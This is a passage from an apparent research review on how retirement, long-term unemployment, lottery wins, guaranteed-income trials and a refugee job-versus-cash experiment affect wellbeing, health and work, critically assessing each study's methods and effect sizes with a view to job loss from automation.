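Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, applied this method to 8,113 Americans in a large panel study of people over 50. Every four years between 2006 and 2016, participants rated seven statements such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me" from 1 to 6. They left out anyone who had been unemployed, disabled or outside the labour force at any interview, and counted partly retired people as retired.

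They analysed the same data in three ways, and the sign of the result changed.

| Method | Difference in sense of purpose (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people compared with workers, allowing for age | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Pension-age method, same people over time | +0.32 | +0.07 to +0.57 |

On a bell curve, a gain of 0.32 SD would move someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile, though the true figure could be anywhere from the 53rd to the 72nd. Adjusting for changes in health, income and marital status barely altered the estimate. The gain was 0.37 SD for people retired for up to four years and 0.20 SD for those retired for four to eight years, but the later figure could be due to chance. The benefit may fade over time, but the two intervals overlap too much to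 establish this.

Retirement may look harmful in the table's second row but not its third because the third method removes the influence of illness and bereavement. The two rows also describe different people. The second averages over everyone who retired, including those who left jobs they loved, while the third covers only people who retired because of the pension.

Compared with the whole sample, people who retired because they had reached 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their work, 48% less likely to have above-median earnings and 36% less likely to have a degree. Their health and sense of purpose had been similar to everyone else's. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the gain in purpose came from lower-paid people leaving jobs they disliked. That is a reasonable inference from these differences, but the study did not estimate the effect separately for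 well-paid people who enjoyed their jobs, and those people may still lose purpose when they retire.

A Dutch panel study, *Does Retirement Change What Individuals Value in Life?* (2023), makes it less likely that retirees feel purposeful because they have stopped caring about what work gave them. It followed 5,034 employees aged 60 to 65 for three years and asked how much they valued self-development, social status and contributing to society. Those who chose to retire fully came to value these things only very slightly less than those who carried on in their careers.

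### Retiring from unemployment

Retirement changes an employed person's income, schedule and the people they spend time with, but for someone who has been unemployed for years it changes little except their social category. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used this difference to test how much the category itself matters. It drew on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's theory that people gain or lose wellbeing according to how well they meet the expectations attached to their social group. Society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. If failing to meet that expectation explains much of the misery of unemployment, unemployed people should become more satisfied as soon as they count as retired, while employed people should notice little difference.

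The team used German interviews from 1984 to 2009 in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, the average barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. Among 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47. For comparison, the team notes in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that getting married raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points. After adjusting for income, health and other circumstances, the gain from retiring was clear among long-term unemployed men, but among women only for those who had also been unemployed earlier in their lives.

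Hetschko and colleagues also looked for the lasting loss of satisfaction that Clark and Lepinteur found among retirees who had once been unemployed. People who retired from unemployment remained about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who retired from a job. But among those who still had a job three years before retiring, most of this gap already existed then. When the team compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, they found no lasting effect from the last spell of unemployment. This is compatible with Clark and Lepinteur's result, because they counted unemployment over a whole working life, and earlier spells may have lowered people's satisfaction long before the German team's comparison began.

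Hetschko and colleagues conclude that the lasting harm of unemployment comes solely from failing to meet the norm of working. They argue that missing routine and social contact cannot matter much in the long run, because satisfaction recovered when unemployed people retired, even though their routine and social contact did not change. This conclusion is too strong, because retirement also ends the job search and uncertainty about next year's income, and the team could adjust only for the search. In their data, people who had been looking for work gained more from retiring, which suggests that the relief was partly practical.

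A replication in twelve European countries supports the main finding. *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed* (Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel, 2019) compared interviews from 2006–07 and 2011–12 with 2,163 people who retired in between. Those who had been unemployed gained 0.36 points more than those who had been working, almost the same as in Germany. Adjusting for health, money and other differences reduced their disadvantage from 0.81 points to 0.51. People who had lost their jobs through closures, layoffs or expiring contracts gained 0.42 points more than former workers. People who had left by choice or by agreement gained almost nothing extra, but there were only 43 of them. Homemakers and people too ill to work showed no clear change, which makes sense if nobody had reproached them for not having a job.

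The exceptions were Sweden, Belgium and Poland, where unemployed people didn't gain from retiring. The sample included only 212 unemployed people across twelve countries, so we shouldn't read much into the result for any one country. More seriously, Ponomarenko and colleagues had no comparison group of people who stayed unemployed, so they couldn't rule out that satisfaction would have risen even without retirement.

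In *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the norm from the other effects of retirement by studying unemployed men who did not retire when other men their age became able to. The earliest pension age in the ten European countries they studied ranged from 56 to 64, depending on the country and year of birth, so they could compare unemployed men whose age group had just become eligible with unemployed men whose age group had not.

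The share of unemployed men with symptoms indicating depression fell by 15 to 23 percentage points after their age group became eligible for a pension, depending on the comparison group. The fall was 18 points in the first year or so and about 37 points after four to five years, as more of their contemporaries retired. Many of these men began to describe themselves as retired, although they drew no pension. Women, employed men and disabled men showed no such improvement. The team found no sign that better benefits, the prospect of a secure pension or company being easier to find during the day had caused the change.

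The direction of this result is more believable than its size. At age 50, the gap in depression between unemployed and employed men was almost 20 points. The estimated improvement would close that whole gap, but the share of men in retirement rose by only 10 to 12 points on average. Men who took a pension also left the unemployed group, and those who remained may have differed from them.

Even a much smaller effect would be important. Clark's finding that unemployment hurts less in regions where it is common was hard to interpret, because jobs are also scarcer there. A pension age changes what is normal without making jobs scarcer. The results for unemployed men in this study are therefore some of the best evidence available on how people without work fare when not working becomes normal around them, as it would if machines took over most jobs.

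### Health

Gorry and colleagues used pension ages to study the health of Americans between 1992 and 2012. In simple comparisons, retirees had more diagnosed illnesses than workers. When the study used pension ages, this difference disappeared and retirees rated their own health as better. Trouble with everyday movements, such as climbing stairs or getting up from a chair, increased slightly at first but decreased after four or more years. Retirees did not go to the doctor more often, so extra medical care is unlikely to explain the improvement.

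They also found that retirement raised agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" by about half a standard deviation, which is surprisingly large given that German retirees showed no effect. The American survey did not ask these questions until 2004, so the team estimated people's earlier answers from their health, depression scores and other characteristics. Part of the measured gain in life satisfaction may therefore be a gain in health. The published version (2018) again finds that self-reported health, mental health and life satisfaction all improve.

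Large effects are rare in the wider literature. *Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework* (Filomena and Picchio, 2022) collected 308 estimates from 85 articles. The average effect of retirement on health was very small and barely distinguishable from zero. The paper's counts for each kind of outcome show where the studies disagree.

| Outcome | Worse after retirement | No clear effect | Better after retirement |
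|---|---|---|---|
| General health, mostly as people rate it themselves | 5 | 17 | 24 |
| Mental health | 12 | 60 | 33 |
| Physical health | 10 | 47 | 14 |
| Use of health care | 1 | 30 | 13 |
| Death | 8 | 32 | 2 |

Most estimates show no clear effect, which may mean that retirement does little or that the studies were too small to tell. The results are most favourable when people rate their own health. Retirement may relieve tiredness and stress that medical measures miss, or people may judge their health by a different standard once they stop working. A retired bricklayer, for example, no longer has to consider whether he is fit enough to lay bricks. Physical measurements are less encouraging. *Does retirement reduce familiarity with Information and Communication Technology?* cites mixed results for biological markers of health, and a European study in which retirement made men more likely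 to become obese, especially men leaving strenuous jobs.

### Deaths at 62

Only two estimates in the table show retirement clearly reducing deaths, and the best-known American study found an increase. Fitzpatrick and Moore, in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, used US death records with exact dates of birth and death, and found that men's death rate rises by about 2% immediately after they turn 62. The rise for women was smaller and uncertain. According to a 2018 summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, this amounts to about 11,000 extra deaths in the year after the 62nd birthday over the 34 years of the study. No other age showed a similar jump, nor did 62 before pensions became available at that age.

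Since most men do not retire at exactly 62, the risk of death for those who do must have risen by more than 2%. Dividing as before, with the 17-point jump in retirement from the study of purpose, gives 2 ÷ 0.17, or about 12%. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different years and the share of men who retire at 62 has varied. It is still far below the 50% to 100% increase that Sullivan and von Wachter found in the year after a mass layoff.

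The extra deaths were concentrated among unmarried men and men without a high school diploma. Traffic accidents, lung cancer and chronic lung disease accounted for nearly half of these deaths. Lung cancer takes years to develop, so retirement cannot have caused it within months. But other research finds that smoking increases at 62, which could hasten the death of a man whose lungs are already damaged.

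A small rise in deaths after retirement is compatible with the finding that Americans with less education gain purpose when they retire at 62, because a few additional deaths barely change the average answers of thousands of survivors. A man who lives alone and smokes may lose his only regular reason to leave the house, while most of his former colleagues are glad to be rid of the job.

### The dispute over "mental retirement"

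*Mental Retirement*, a 2010 paper by the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis, argued that people's memory declines when they stop working. They compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries. People in their early sixties remembered fewer words from a list in countries where more of them had retired, and the pension-age method suggested that retirement was the cause. A job may keep the mind in practice, or the prospect of retiring early may discourage people from learning in their fifties.

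Unlike comparisons by birthday, comparisons between countries can confuse the effects of retirement with those of schooling. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello showed that pension ages in these countries were correlated with years of schooling, which also affects memory in old age. They concluded that differences in schooling explained a large part of the apparent effect of retirement on memory.

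Studies within one country avoid this problem but still disagree. Eric Bonsang and colleagues found that Americans' recall gets worse after retirement, though not immediately. Norma Coe and colleagues, who used employers' offers of early retirement, found no clear effect. The Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy reports that early retirement accelerates cognitive decline in Europe, partly because retirees gradually lose touch with people outside the family, especially friends. Some memory loss is plausible, but its size is uncertain. It probably also depends on the job, since a retiring bookkeeper gives up more mental exercise than a retiring box packer.

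### Chosen and forced retirement

The pension-age method mainly measures how retirement affects people who wanted to retire. Americans don't have to stop working when they become eligible for a pension at 62, so most who do have chosen to. Gorry and colleagues state that their method captures voluntary retirement. This seriously limits what we can learn from it about people replaced by machines, few of whom would have chosen to stop working.

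Filomena and Picchio found that mandatory or involuntary retirement is associated with slightly worse health. They also cite a review in which the economists Andrea Bassanini and Eve Caroli concluded that forcing people to retire and forcing them to keep working do similar harm. If so, much of the harm comes from losing control over the decision, which fits Deci and Ryan's claim that people need autonomy.

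*Depressive Symptomatology in Early Retirees Associated With Reason for Retirement*, a German study, found that among men, those who had chosen to retire early scored 1.8 points lower on a depression questionnaire than those still working. Men who had retired against their will scored about the same as workers, and men who had retired because of illness scored somewhat higher, though that difference could be chance. The study compared different men at one point in time, and those who could afford to choose early retirement probably had less to worry about before they retired.

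Unemployed Germans on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so many of the people who became more satisfied had little say in retiring. This complicates the idea that choice is what matters. They were leaving a situation they disliked for one that society respects. But Hetschko and colleagues counted only people who said they did not intend to work again. They warn that a government cannot make people accept compulsory retirement, and they do not recommend it as a remedy for unemployment.

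### Friends and family

Whether retirement improves a person's life may also depend on whether they still have people to talk to. Settels and Böckerman (2025), in *Impact of Retirement on Quality of Life*, followed 9,249 working people aged 50 to 80 in 14 European countries from 2011 to 2015, and 2,660 of them retired in that time. They measured quality of life with twelve questions about control, autonomy, self-realization and pleasure, scored from 12 to 48. On average, people who retired ended up with the same quality of life as people who kept working.

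The team also asked participants to name up to seven people with whom they discussed important matters. When this circle grew by one person, quality of life rose by about 0.3 points among retirees and by less than 0.1 among workers. When it shrank, quality of life fell more among retirees than among workers. Seeing these people more often, or feeling closer to them, also helped retirees more than workers, but by a smaller margin.

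These differences are modest on a scale where the usual spread is more than five points. They became too small to distinguish from chance when Settels and Böckerman accounted for changes in health. Friends may keep retirees healthy, but retirees who fall ill may also see less of their friends.

Researchers disagree about how retirement affects people's social lives. Pilehvari, You and Lin (2023), in *Retirement's impact on health*, found that retirement harms the health of older Americans, and that changes in their social networks explain 58% of the fall in the chance of reporting good physical health. By contrast, an article from the Luxembourg research institute LISER reports that people in Australia who retire at pension age form stronger relationships and take more part in civic life, and that these gains last. A European study cited by Settels and Böckerman may help reconcile these findings.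 In it, retirees kept about as many close ties as before, and these became more intense, but they tended to lose weaker ties to people such as colleagues. That loss may matter little to someone with a large family, but someone who lives alone may lose most of their company.

### Why retirees are not as unhappy as the unemployed

Pensioners lack much of what Jahoda thought a job provides, and in the pooled surveys they had even less social contact than the unemployed. Yet most studies find that their lives get no worse after retirement, and some find that they improve. This conflicts with the idea that everyone needs the latent functions of employment.

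Part of the answer is that the pooled surveys compared people of very different ages, so they overstate what people lose by retiring. Status explains more, since pensioners have nearly as much of it as workers. Studies from Germany and the rest of Europe show that people who move from unemployment to retirement recover some of their life satisfaction without regaining a routine or colleagues. Jahoda counted status as only one of five benefits of work, but it seems to matter more for life satisfaction than she thought. Status also depends on other people's opinions, which can change, whereas she thought the need for time structure was much more permanent.

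Retirees also gain something to set against their losses. They no longer have the early alarm, the difficult boss or the sore feet, and they can decide how to spend their weekdays. If so, the effect of retirement should depend on the job. Average satisfaction among German retirees stayed level, but about 31% were more satisfied in the year they retired, 31% were less satisfied and the rest gave the same answer as before. Some of these changes are ordinary fluctuation between interviews, but an average change of zero does not mean that retirement leaves everyone unaffected. *Unequal health benefits of retirement revealed* (Macpherson, 2025) reports that researchers in Edinburgh also found that the effect on mental health depends on income, type of job and age at retirement.

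Pensioners may also feel that they have earned their rest. Hetschko and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea and found that people did not need to work right up to retirement to enjoy it. But nearly everyone in these studies had worked for years, and Ponomarenko and colleagues excluded people who had never had a job. We can't learn from pension ages how a 25-year-old would feel with a pension and no career.

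Losing the latent functions of work may take years to do harm. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* followed Europeans over 16 years and found that depressive symptoms improved at first after retirement but worsened in the longer term. The researchers suggest that relief from stress comes early, while people lose social contacts and their identity as workers more slowly. Illness and widowhood also become more common with age, so the later decline may not be entirely due to the absence of work.

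## Lottery wins and guaranteed income

The pension-age studies cover people in their sixties who have already worked for decades. A lottery winner may be only 30, and the prize reduces the need for a wage without the winner being dismissed, falling ill or reaching the usual retirement age. Winners who leave their jobs choose to, and chance decides who gets the money. Lotteries are therefore the cleanest available test of what people do when they no longer need to work for money. If pay were the only reason to work, big winners would leave in large numbers, whereas if Jahoda was right about what else a job provides, most would stay, or leave and regret it.

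### Why the size of a prize is nearly random

Researchers usually compare people who won a lot with people who won a little, since luck decides how much a winning ticket pays. Comparing winners with everyone else could mislead, because people who buy many tickets win more often and may also differ in income, age or temperament.

Even this comparison can mislead if the groups differ in more than luck. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. Some had won a major prize paid out over 20 years, and the others had won a single sum of $100 to $5,000. Among all 496 people, age, schooling and earlier earnings predicted the size of the prize, which they should not do if luck alone decided it. The small winners all held season tickets and were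 older and better educated than the major winners, and people with bigger prizes were less likely to return the questionnaire. Among the 193 people who had won major prizes of less than $2 million, the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used much better data, from three Swedish lotteries, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). The first was for holders of savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest. A larger balance gave more chances to win but did not affect the size of the fixed prizes, so the team could compare, for example, the 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990. In the second, a subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. In the third, winners appeared on a morning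 television show and drew their prize from a stack of tickets.

Within these groups, nothing the team knew about people before the draw predicted how much they won. Official registers supplied their earnings, so almost nobody dropped out of the study. But the players were about seven years older than the average Swede, and in two of the three lotteries they had less education than other people of their age and sex, though their incomes were similar.

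### How much winners cut back

In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used US tax records to follow people of working age who won at least $30,000 in a lottery. They compared these winners with people who won in later years and whose earnings had followed a similar trend until the first group won.

| Study | Players | Earnings | Employment |
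|---|---|---|---|
| Imbens and colleagues | 496 in Massachusetts | Down about 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money | Among the 43 biggest winners, the share with earnings fell from 70% to 33% |
| Cesarini and colleagues | About 201,000 in Sweden | Down 5.5% for a $140,000 prize | Down 2 percentage points for a $140,000 prize |
| Golosov and colleagues | 90,731 across the United States | Down about 10% in the first year after an average win | Down 3.7 percentage points per $100,000 |

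Swedish lottery winners reduced their work only a little, given the size of the prizes. A prize of $140,000 was worth nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, but it led only about two more winners in every hundred to stop working. Most of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours, on average 1.3 fewer a week. Winners cut back almost at once and kept to the change for more than ten years. They did not move to other employers or occupations.

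Americans reacted more strongly. Golosov and colleagues spread each prize over the winner's remaining years of life to get a yearly amount. For every extra dollar a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more, so they used a large part of the money to work less. Imbens and colleagues found a fall in earnings of only 11 cents, but Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth. When they used the same measures, they got similar results. European responses remain smaller on any measure. One reason may be that Sweden's pension system steers most people to retire at 65, whether they win or not.

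For each dollar won, American lottery winners in the top quarter of incomes reduced their wage earnings more than twice as much as those in the bottom quarter. But each $100,000 won made winners in the bottom quarter 5.2 percentage points more likely to stop working, compared with 2.3 points in the top quarter. This fits the American pension study, in which the people who retired at 62 and gained a sense of purpose were mostly lower paid and less happy in their jobs.

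Income from self-employment fell after lottery wins in both Sweden and the United States. These results do not fit the hope, held by some supporters of guaranteed income, that people with financial security will start businesses.

Most of these prizes were too small to live on for life. The median American win was worth about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year spread over the winner's remaining life, so it is unsurprising that most winners kept working. The 43 biggest winners in Massachusetts, whose prizes averaged $160,000 a year for 20 years, came much closer to not needing to work. The share of them with earnings fell from 70% in the year before the win to 33% six years after it. Among people with small prizes, the share fell from 69% to 57%, partly because many were reaching retirement age. The big prizes therefore account for roughly 25 points of the 37-point fall. This estimate is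 very rough because the group is so small, but it implies that about a third of the workers in it stopped because of the money.

### Why many winners keep working

Researchers have also surveyed lottery winners, because tax records show what winners did but not why. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao received usable answers from 117 people in Ohio and Iowa who had won $3.63 million on average. Only 14.5% had stopped working altogether, and 63% were still working full time for the same employer. Those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, so those who stopped must have won nearly $10 million on average.

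Winners who said that work was important to them, or who liked their jobs, were less likely to have stopped working. Valuing work made the most difference among people with very large prizes, as we would expect, because someone with a small prize has to keep working whatever they think of it. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million called the money "just a bonus that came my way".

Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and all answered after the win. People who have kept a job they could afford to leave have a motive to say that work matters to them. Arvey and colleagues also cite surveys by the sociologist Roy Kaplan. In one, 11% of all winners had quit their jobs, while in another nearly 80% of million-dollar winners had.

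A Swedish survey from 2005 had a higher response rate, 57%. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, report that fewer than 12% of the winners had quit, 16% had shortened their hours, about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, and 62% had done none of these things. The leave was mostly a holiday. Sellerberg (2011), reviewing Anna Hedenus's doctoral thesis on the same winners, notes that nearly all of it lasted less than a month. Those who had left work were around 60 and said they had other reasons for leaving.

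Berglund (2009), in *Viljan att förvärvsarbeta efter en lotterivinst* ("The will to work after a lottery win"), analysed the 227 people in this survey who were working when they won and had not yet reached retirement. They had won just over 2 million kronor on average, or about $280,000, and 21% of them spent less time in paid work afterwards. The odds of cutting back rose by 4% for every extra 100,000 kronor won. The odds were less than a third as high among people who fully agreed that having a job was very important to them, and about a third as high among those who had worked in an encouraging atmosphere.

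Other people's opinions mattered most. Winners whose family and friends expected them to take more time off had nearly four times the odds of cutting back on work. Most research on unemployment treats social expectations as pressure to work, but here they also pushed people towards leisure. These expectations would presumably change if most people stopped working, but today's winners tell us little about how much. The survey cannot show whether the expectations came before the winners' own wish for time off, since people who wanted more time off may have told their families so.

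Winners may also understate how much has changed, because, Sellerberg suspects, many feel they ought to remain the person they were before. She argues that even unspent money can change a job, because an employee who could resign is in a stronger position with the boss. Some winners Hedenus interviewed had tired of their bosses and resigned, usually to look for another job.

A lottery win that frees someone from having to work increases their autonomy, in Deci and Ryan's sense. A clerk who worked to pay the rent may keep the same job after winning, but by choice. The clerk's wellbeing could improve with no visible change in behaviour.

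### The 1978 study of winners and accident victims

For decades, the best-known finding on lottery winners was that they end up no happier than anyone else. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman reported it in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), after interviewing 22 winners of the Illinois lottery, 22 people living in the same areas, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected winners to be disappointed because ordinary pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures money could buy would soon become routine. The winners did not rate themselves happier than their neighbours, and they took less pleasure in everyday events.

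Popular accounts turned this into a general law. *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, in The New Republic, uses this study to argue that a lottery cannot buy happiness. The accident victims in the study were clearly less happy than the lottery winners or the winners' neighbours, although other accounts have reported that paralysed people are as happy as lottery winners. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, their neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

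The comparison between winners and neighbours is too small to support any conclusion. The averages of two groups of 22 people drawn from the same population will differ by chance, with a standard error of √(1/22 + 1/22), or about 0.30 SD, so a difference has to reach about 0.6 SD to be statistically significant. The gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was 0.25 SD in the studies that Gedikli and colleagues pooled, so a study of this size would usually miss an effect as large as that of unemployment.

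The sample was also selective. *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, gives a non-response rate of 48% among winners. Nobody had interviewed the winners before they won, so those who took little pleasure in everyday events may always have been that way. The theory behind the study also has problems. The Replication Index (2026) points out that if people adapted to everything, nobody would stay happy for long, yet some couples live happily together for 50 years.

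### Later studies of winners' wellbeing

Panel studies can compare lottery winners with their earlier selves. In *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, Gardner and Oswald followed a random sample of British people, some of whom won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years after the win, the winners' mental health had improved by 1.4 points on the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for distress, compared with people who had won nothing or very little. The standard deviation of scores in Britain is between five and six points, so the improvement was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Unemployment harms mental health by a similar amount, and winnings of this size would rarely allow anyone to stop working.

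The German evidence changed as the number of winners grew. *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)*, another entry in the World Database of Happiness, records an early analysis of 198 winners, in which the larger winners had gained an average of €31,539. Their life satisfaction was 0.24 points lower than that of small winners about six months after the win, 0.28 points lower a year later and 0.20 points higher in the third year. Each of these differences could have been due to chance.

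Oswald and Winkelmann later returned to the question in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (2019), using new data from the German panel, and found that winners became more satisfied with their income. According to Newser's *Winning the Lottery Is No Curse*, the analysis covered 342 winners of at least $2,770, whose satisfaction with life overall also rose, most of all after big wins. This does not really conflict with the earlier German result, because that sample was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain. The newer estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on only 342 winners, most of whom won small prizes.

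Physical health seems to change little. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (2016), by Cesarini and colleagues, found that Swedish lottery wins had no effect on adults' death rates or use of health care, except possibly a small drop in the use of drugs for mental health problems. The study could rule out an effect on deaths even a sixth as large as the difference between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Much of the link between wealth and long life must therefore have causes other than wealth itself, at least in a country with public health care.

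We can't tell from this evidence how the winners who stopped working have fared. In Sweden, a prize of $140,000 led about two in a hundred winners to stop working, so the average wellbeing of all winners mostly reflects people who still have jobs and now also have more money. The method used in the pension-age studies can't isolate the effect of quitting, because a large prize also affects wellbeing in other ways. Comparing winners who quit with winners who stayed would not isolate it either, because their reasons for quitting or staying probably also affect their happiness.

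### Trials of guaranteed income

A guaranteed income is regular cash paid with no duty to work or look for work. In a randomized trial, researchers choose who can take part and how long the payments last, so they don't have to rely on people who buy lottery tickets. In the early 1970s, the United States ran several trials of a related idea, the negative income tax, which gave families a guaranteed sum that shrank as their earnings rose. Imbens and colleagues consider the results of limited value because the payments lasted only three to five years, the sums were modest and many families dropped out.

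The largest recent American trial began in late 2020. The research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their households earned about $30,000 a year on average, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%.

The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. Recipients earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in training, though younger recipients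 may have taken more formal education.

This matches what lottery winners do. Recipients collected $36,000 over three years, about the size of the smallest wins that Golosov and colleagues counted. People who won between $30,000 and $300,000 earned at least $5.50 a year less for every $100 they won. At that rate, a $36,000 win would reduce earnings by about $2,000 a year, close to the $1,500 fall in the trial. The comparison is crude, because poorer winners cut their earnings less than richer ones, but it suggests that people treat a three-year grant as a modest win, easing off slightly without rearranging their lives.

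Sarah Miller and colleagues studied the same people in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). In the first year, recipients felt much less stress and had less trouble affording food. The gains in mental health had disappeared by the second year, although the payments continued. Physical health did not improve on any measure, including blood tests. Recipients went to hospital more often and spent about $20 more a month on medical care.

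The German trial, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, had more positive results. Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that campaigns for a basic income, ran it with the research institute DIW Berlin. A little over 100 people received €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024, and about 1,600 others did not. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone, and initially had a net income of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. In results published in 2025, recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives and had better mental health. Recipients were also more likely to change jobs, which fits Sellerberg's view that money strengthens an employee's position.

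### Why the two trials disagree about wellbeing

The German payments were larger relative to people's needs. Each recipient had nobody else to support, and the payments added between 46% and 109% to their income. Many American recipients shared their 40% increase with children or a partner. Someone with a steady job and few obligations can turn extra cash into savings and free evenings, but for a parent with debts, an unreliable car and unpredictable shifts, $1,000 a month may solve only the most pressing problem. That would explain why stress fell at first and then returned. Prices rose steeply in both countries during the trials, so inflation alone cannot explain the difference.

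The American trial is also more precise than the German one. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, its margin of error for differences in average scores is about 0.08 SD. The German trial had a little over 100 recipients, and its margin is about 0.2 SD before any adjustment for earlier answers. The German gains may well be real, but their size is uncertain.

Publicity may also have inflated the reported gains in satisfaction. More than two million people applied to join the German trial, many presumably because they liked the idea of a basic income. Recipients knew they had been lucky and that the country was watching, and members of the comparison group knew what they had missed. This knowledge could affect how people rate their lives, so the evidence on working hours is more trustworthy than the evidence on satisfaction. In the American trial, the comparison group received a small payment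 each month, and some of the health measures were not self-reported.

The American finding deserves more weight, at least for people on low incomes, because that trial had a larger sample and included blood tests. But neither trial found that money without a duty to work made people worse off. If the freedom not to work seriously harmed mental health, we should expect some sign of it in the American data, which were precise enough to detect even a small decline.

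### Temporary money among people who work

The trials are only a weak test of the freedom to stop working, because hardly anyone in them stopped. An American recipient could not live on $1,000 a month, and a German who gave up a career for €1,200 a month would have needed another job three years later. Because the payments were temporary, it made sense to keep working and save some of the money. A lifelong income might lead many more people to stop, as the biggest lottery prizes in Massachusetts did, but we do not know how they would feel after ten years. Neither trial compared the cash with a job at equal pay.

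Recipients also lived among people who still worked. Their friends were busy during the day, and employers, schools and clubs kept their usual hours. Golosov and colleagues chose lotteries because a win changes one household's wealth without changing anything else, including wages and prices. This makes it easy to isolate the effect of money, but lotteries cannot show what would happen if everyone received an income at once. Employers might raise wages to attract people who no longer needed them, more friends might be free during the day, and having a job might matter less to a person's social standing. The pension-age study of unemployed men suggests that such changes in social norms can improve mental health.

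Winners and trial recipients also kept the option of working. The bus driver with $20 million could go on driving because somebody still needed a driver. If a self-driving bus had taken over the route, the driver would have had the same money but could not have chosen to stay.

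## Trials that offer work or shorten working hours

Studies of lottery winners and guaranteed income can't show what a job adds beyond the money, because the recipients didn't have to work for it. Researchers can test this by giving some people a job and others the same sum without work. They can also change how many hours people work, because a society with less necessary work might share it out rather than leave some people with none.

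### A job or the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley et al., 2022) compared having a job with receiving the same money without working, among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017. Bangladesh bars them from formal jobs, and limits on movement keep most of them from finding informal work. Only 11% of the people in the trial had worked in the previous month. They spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

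The team recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, in 149 neighbourhood blocks of five participants each. It randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | What they did | Weekly payment | Wellbeing index compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | Answered a five-minute survey each week | 50 taka ($0.60) | |
| Cash | 165 | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06, which could be chance |
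| Work | 415 | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | 450 taka on average | +0.21 |

The team estimates that 450 taka could at least double weekly consumption for people who lived mainly on rations. The workers walked round their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The team told them that aid organizations needed the information to plan their services. The team could withhold pay for careless work but never threatened to dismiss anyone.

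The index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, sense of control, social contact, self-worth and feelings of stability, each measured in standard deviations (SD), and it rose by 0.21 SD. The difference between the job and the cash was very unlikely to be due to chance. The job reduced depression by 0.24 SD. By comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 SD more depressed than those who had not. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where it is hard to score higher just to please an interviewer.

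Life satisfaction was the exception. It rose clearly in both the cash group and the work group, so the trial does not show that a job raises it more than money does. This matters when comparing the trial with research on unemployment, much of which relies on life satisfaction.

At the end of the eight weeks, the team offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. It then drew a wage at random, and anyone who had asked for more did not get the work, so workers had no reason to exaggerate. Almost everyone (97%) wanted the extra week, and 73% of them were willing to work it for nothing. The team then offered most of these volunteers up to 200 taka to answer a short survey instead. That was about as much as the average participant had in savings, yet 78% still chose the unpaid work.

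Of everyone who had held the job, 70% would work for nothing and 55% would also turn down the 200 taka. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the published article, gives the same figures. The abstract gives 66%, but multiplying the shares from the separate steps gives 55%.

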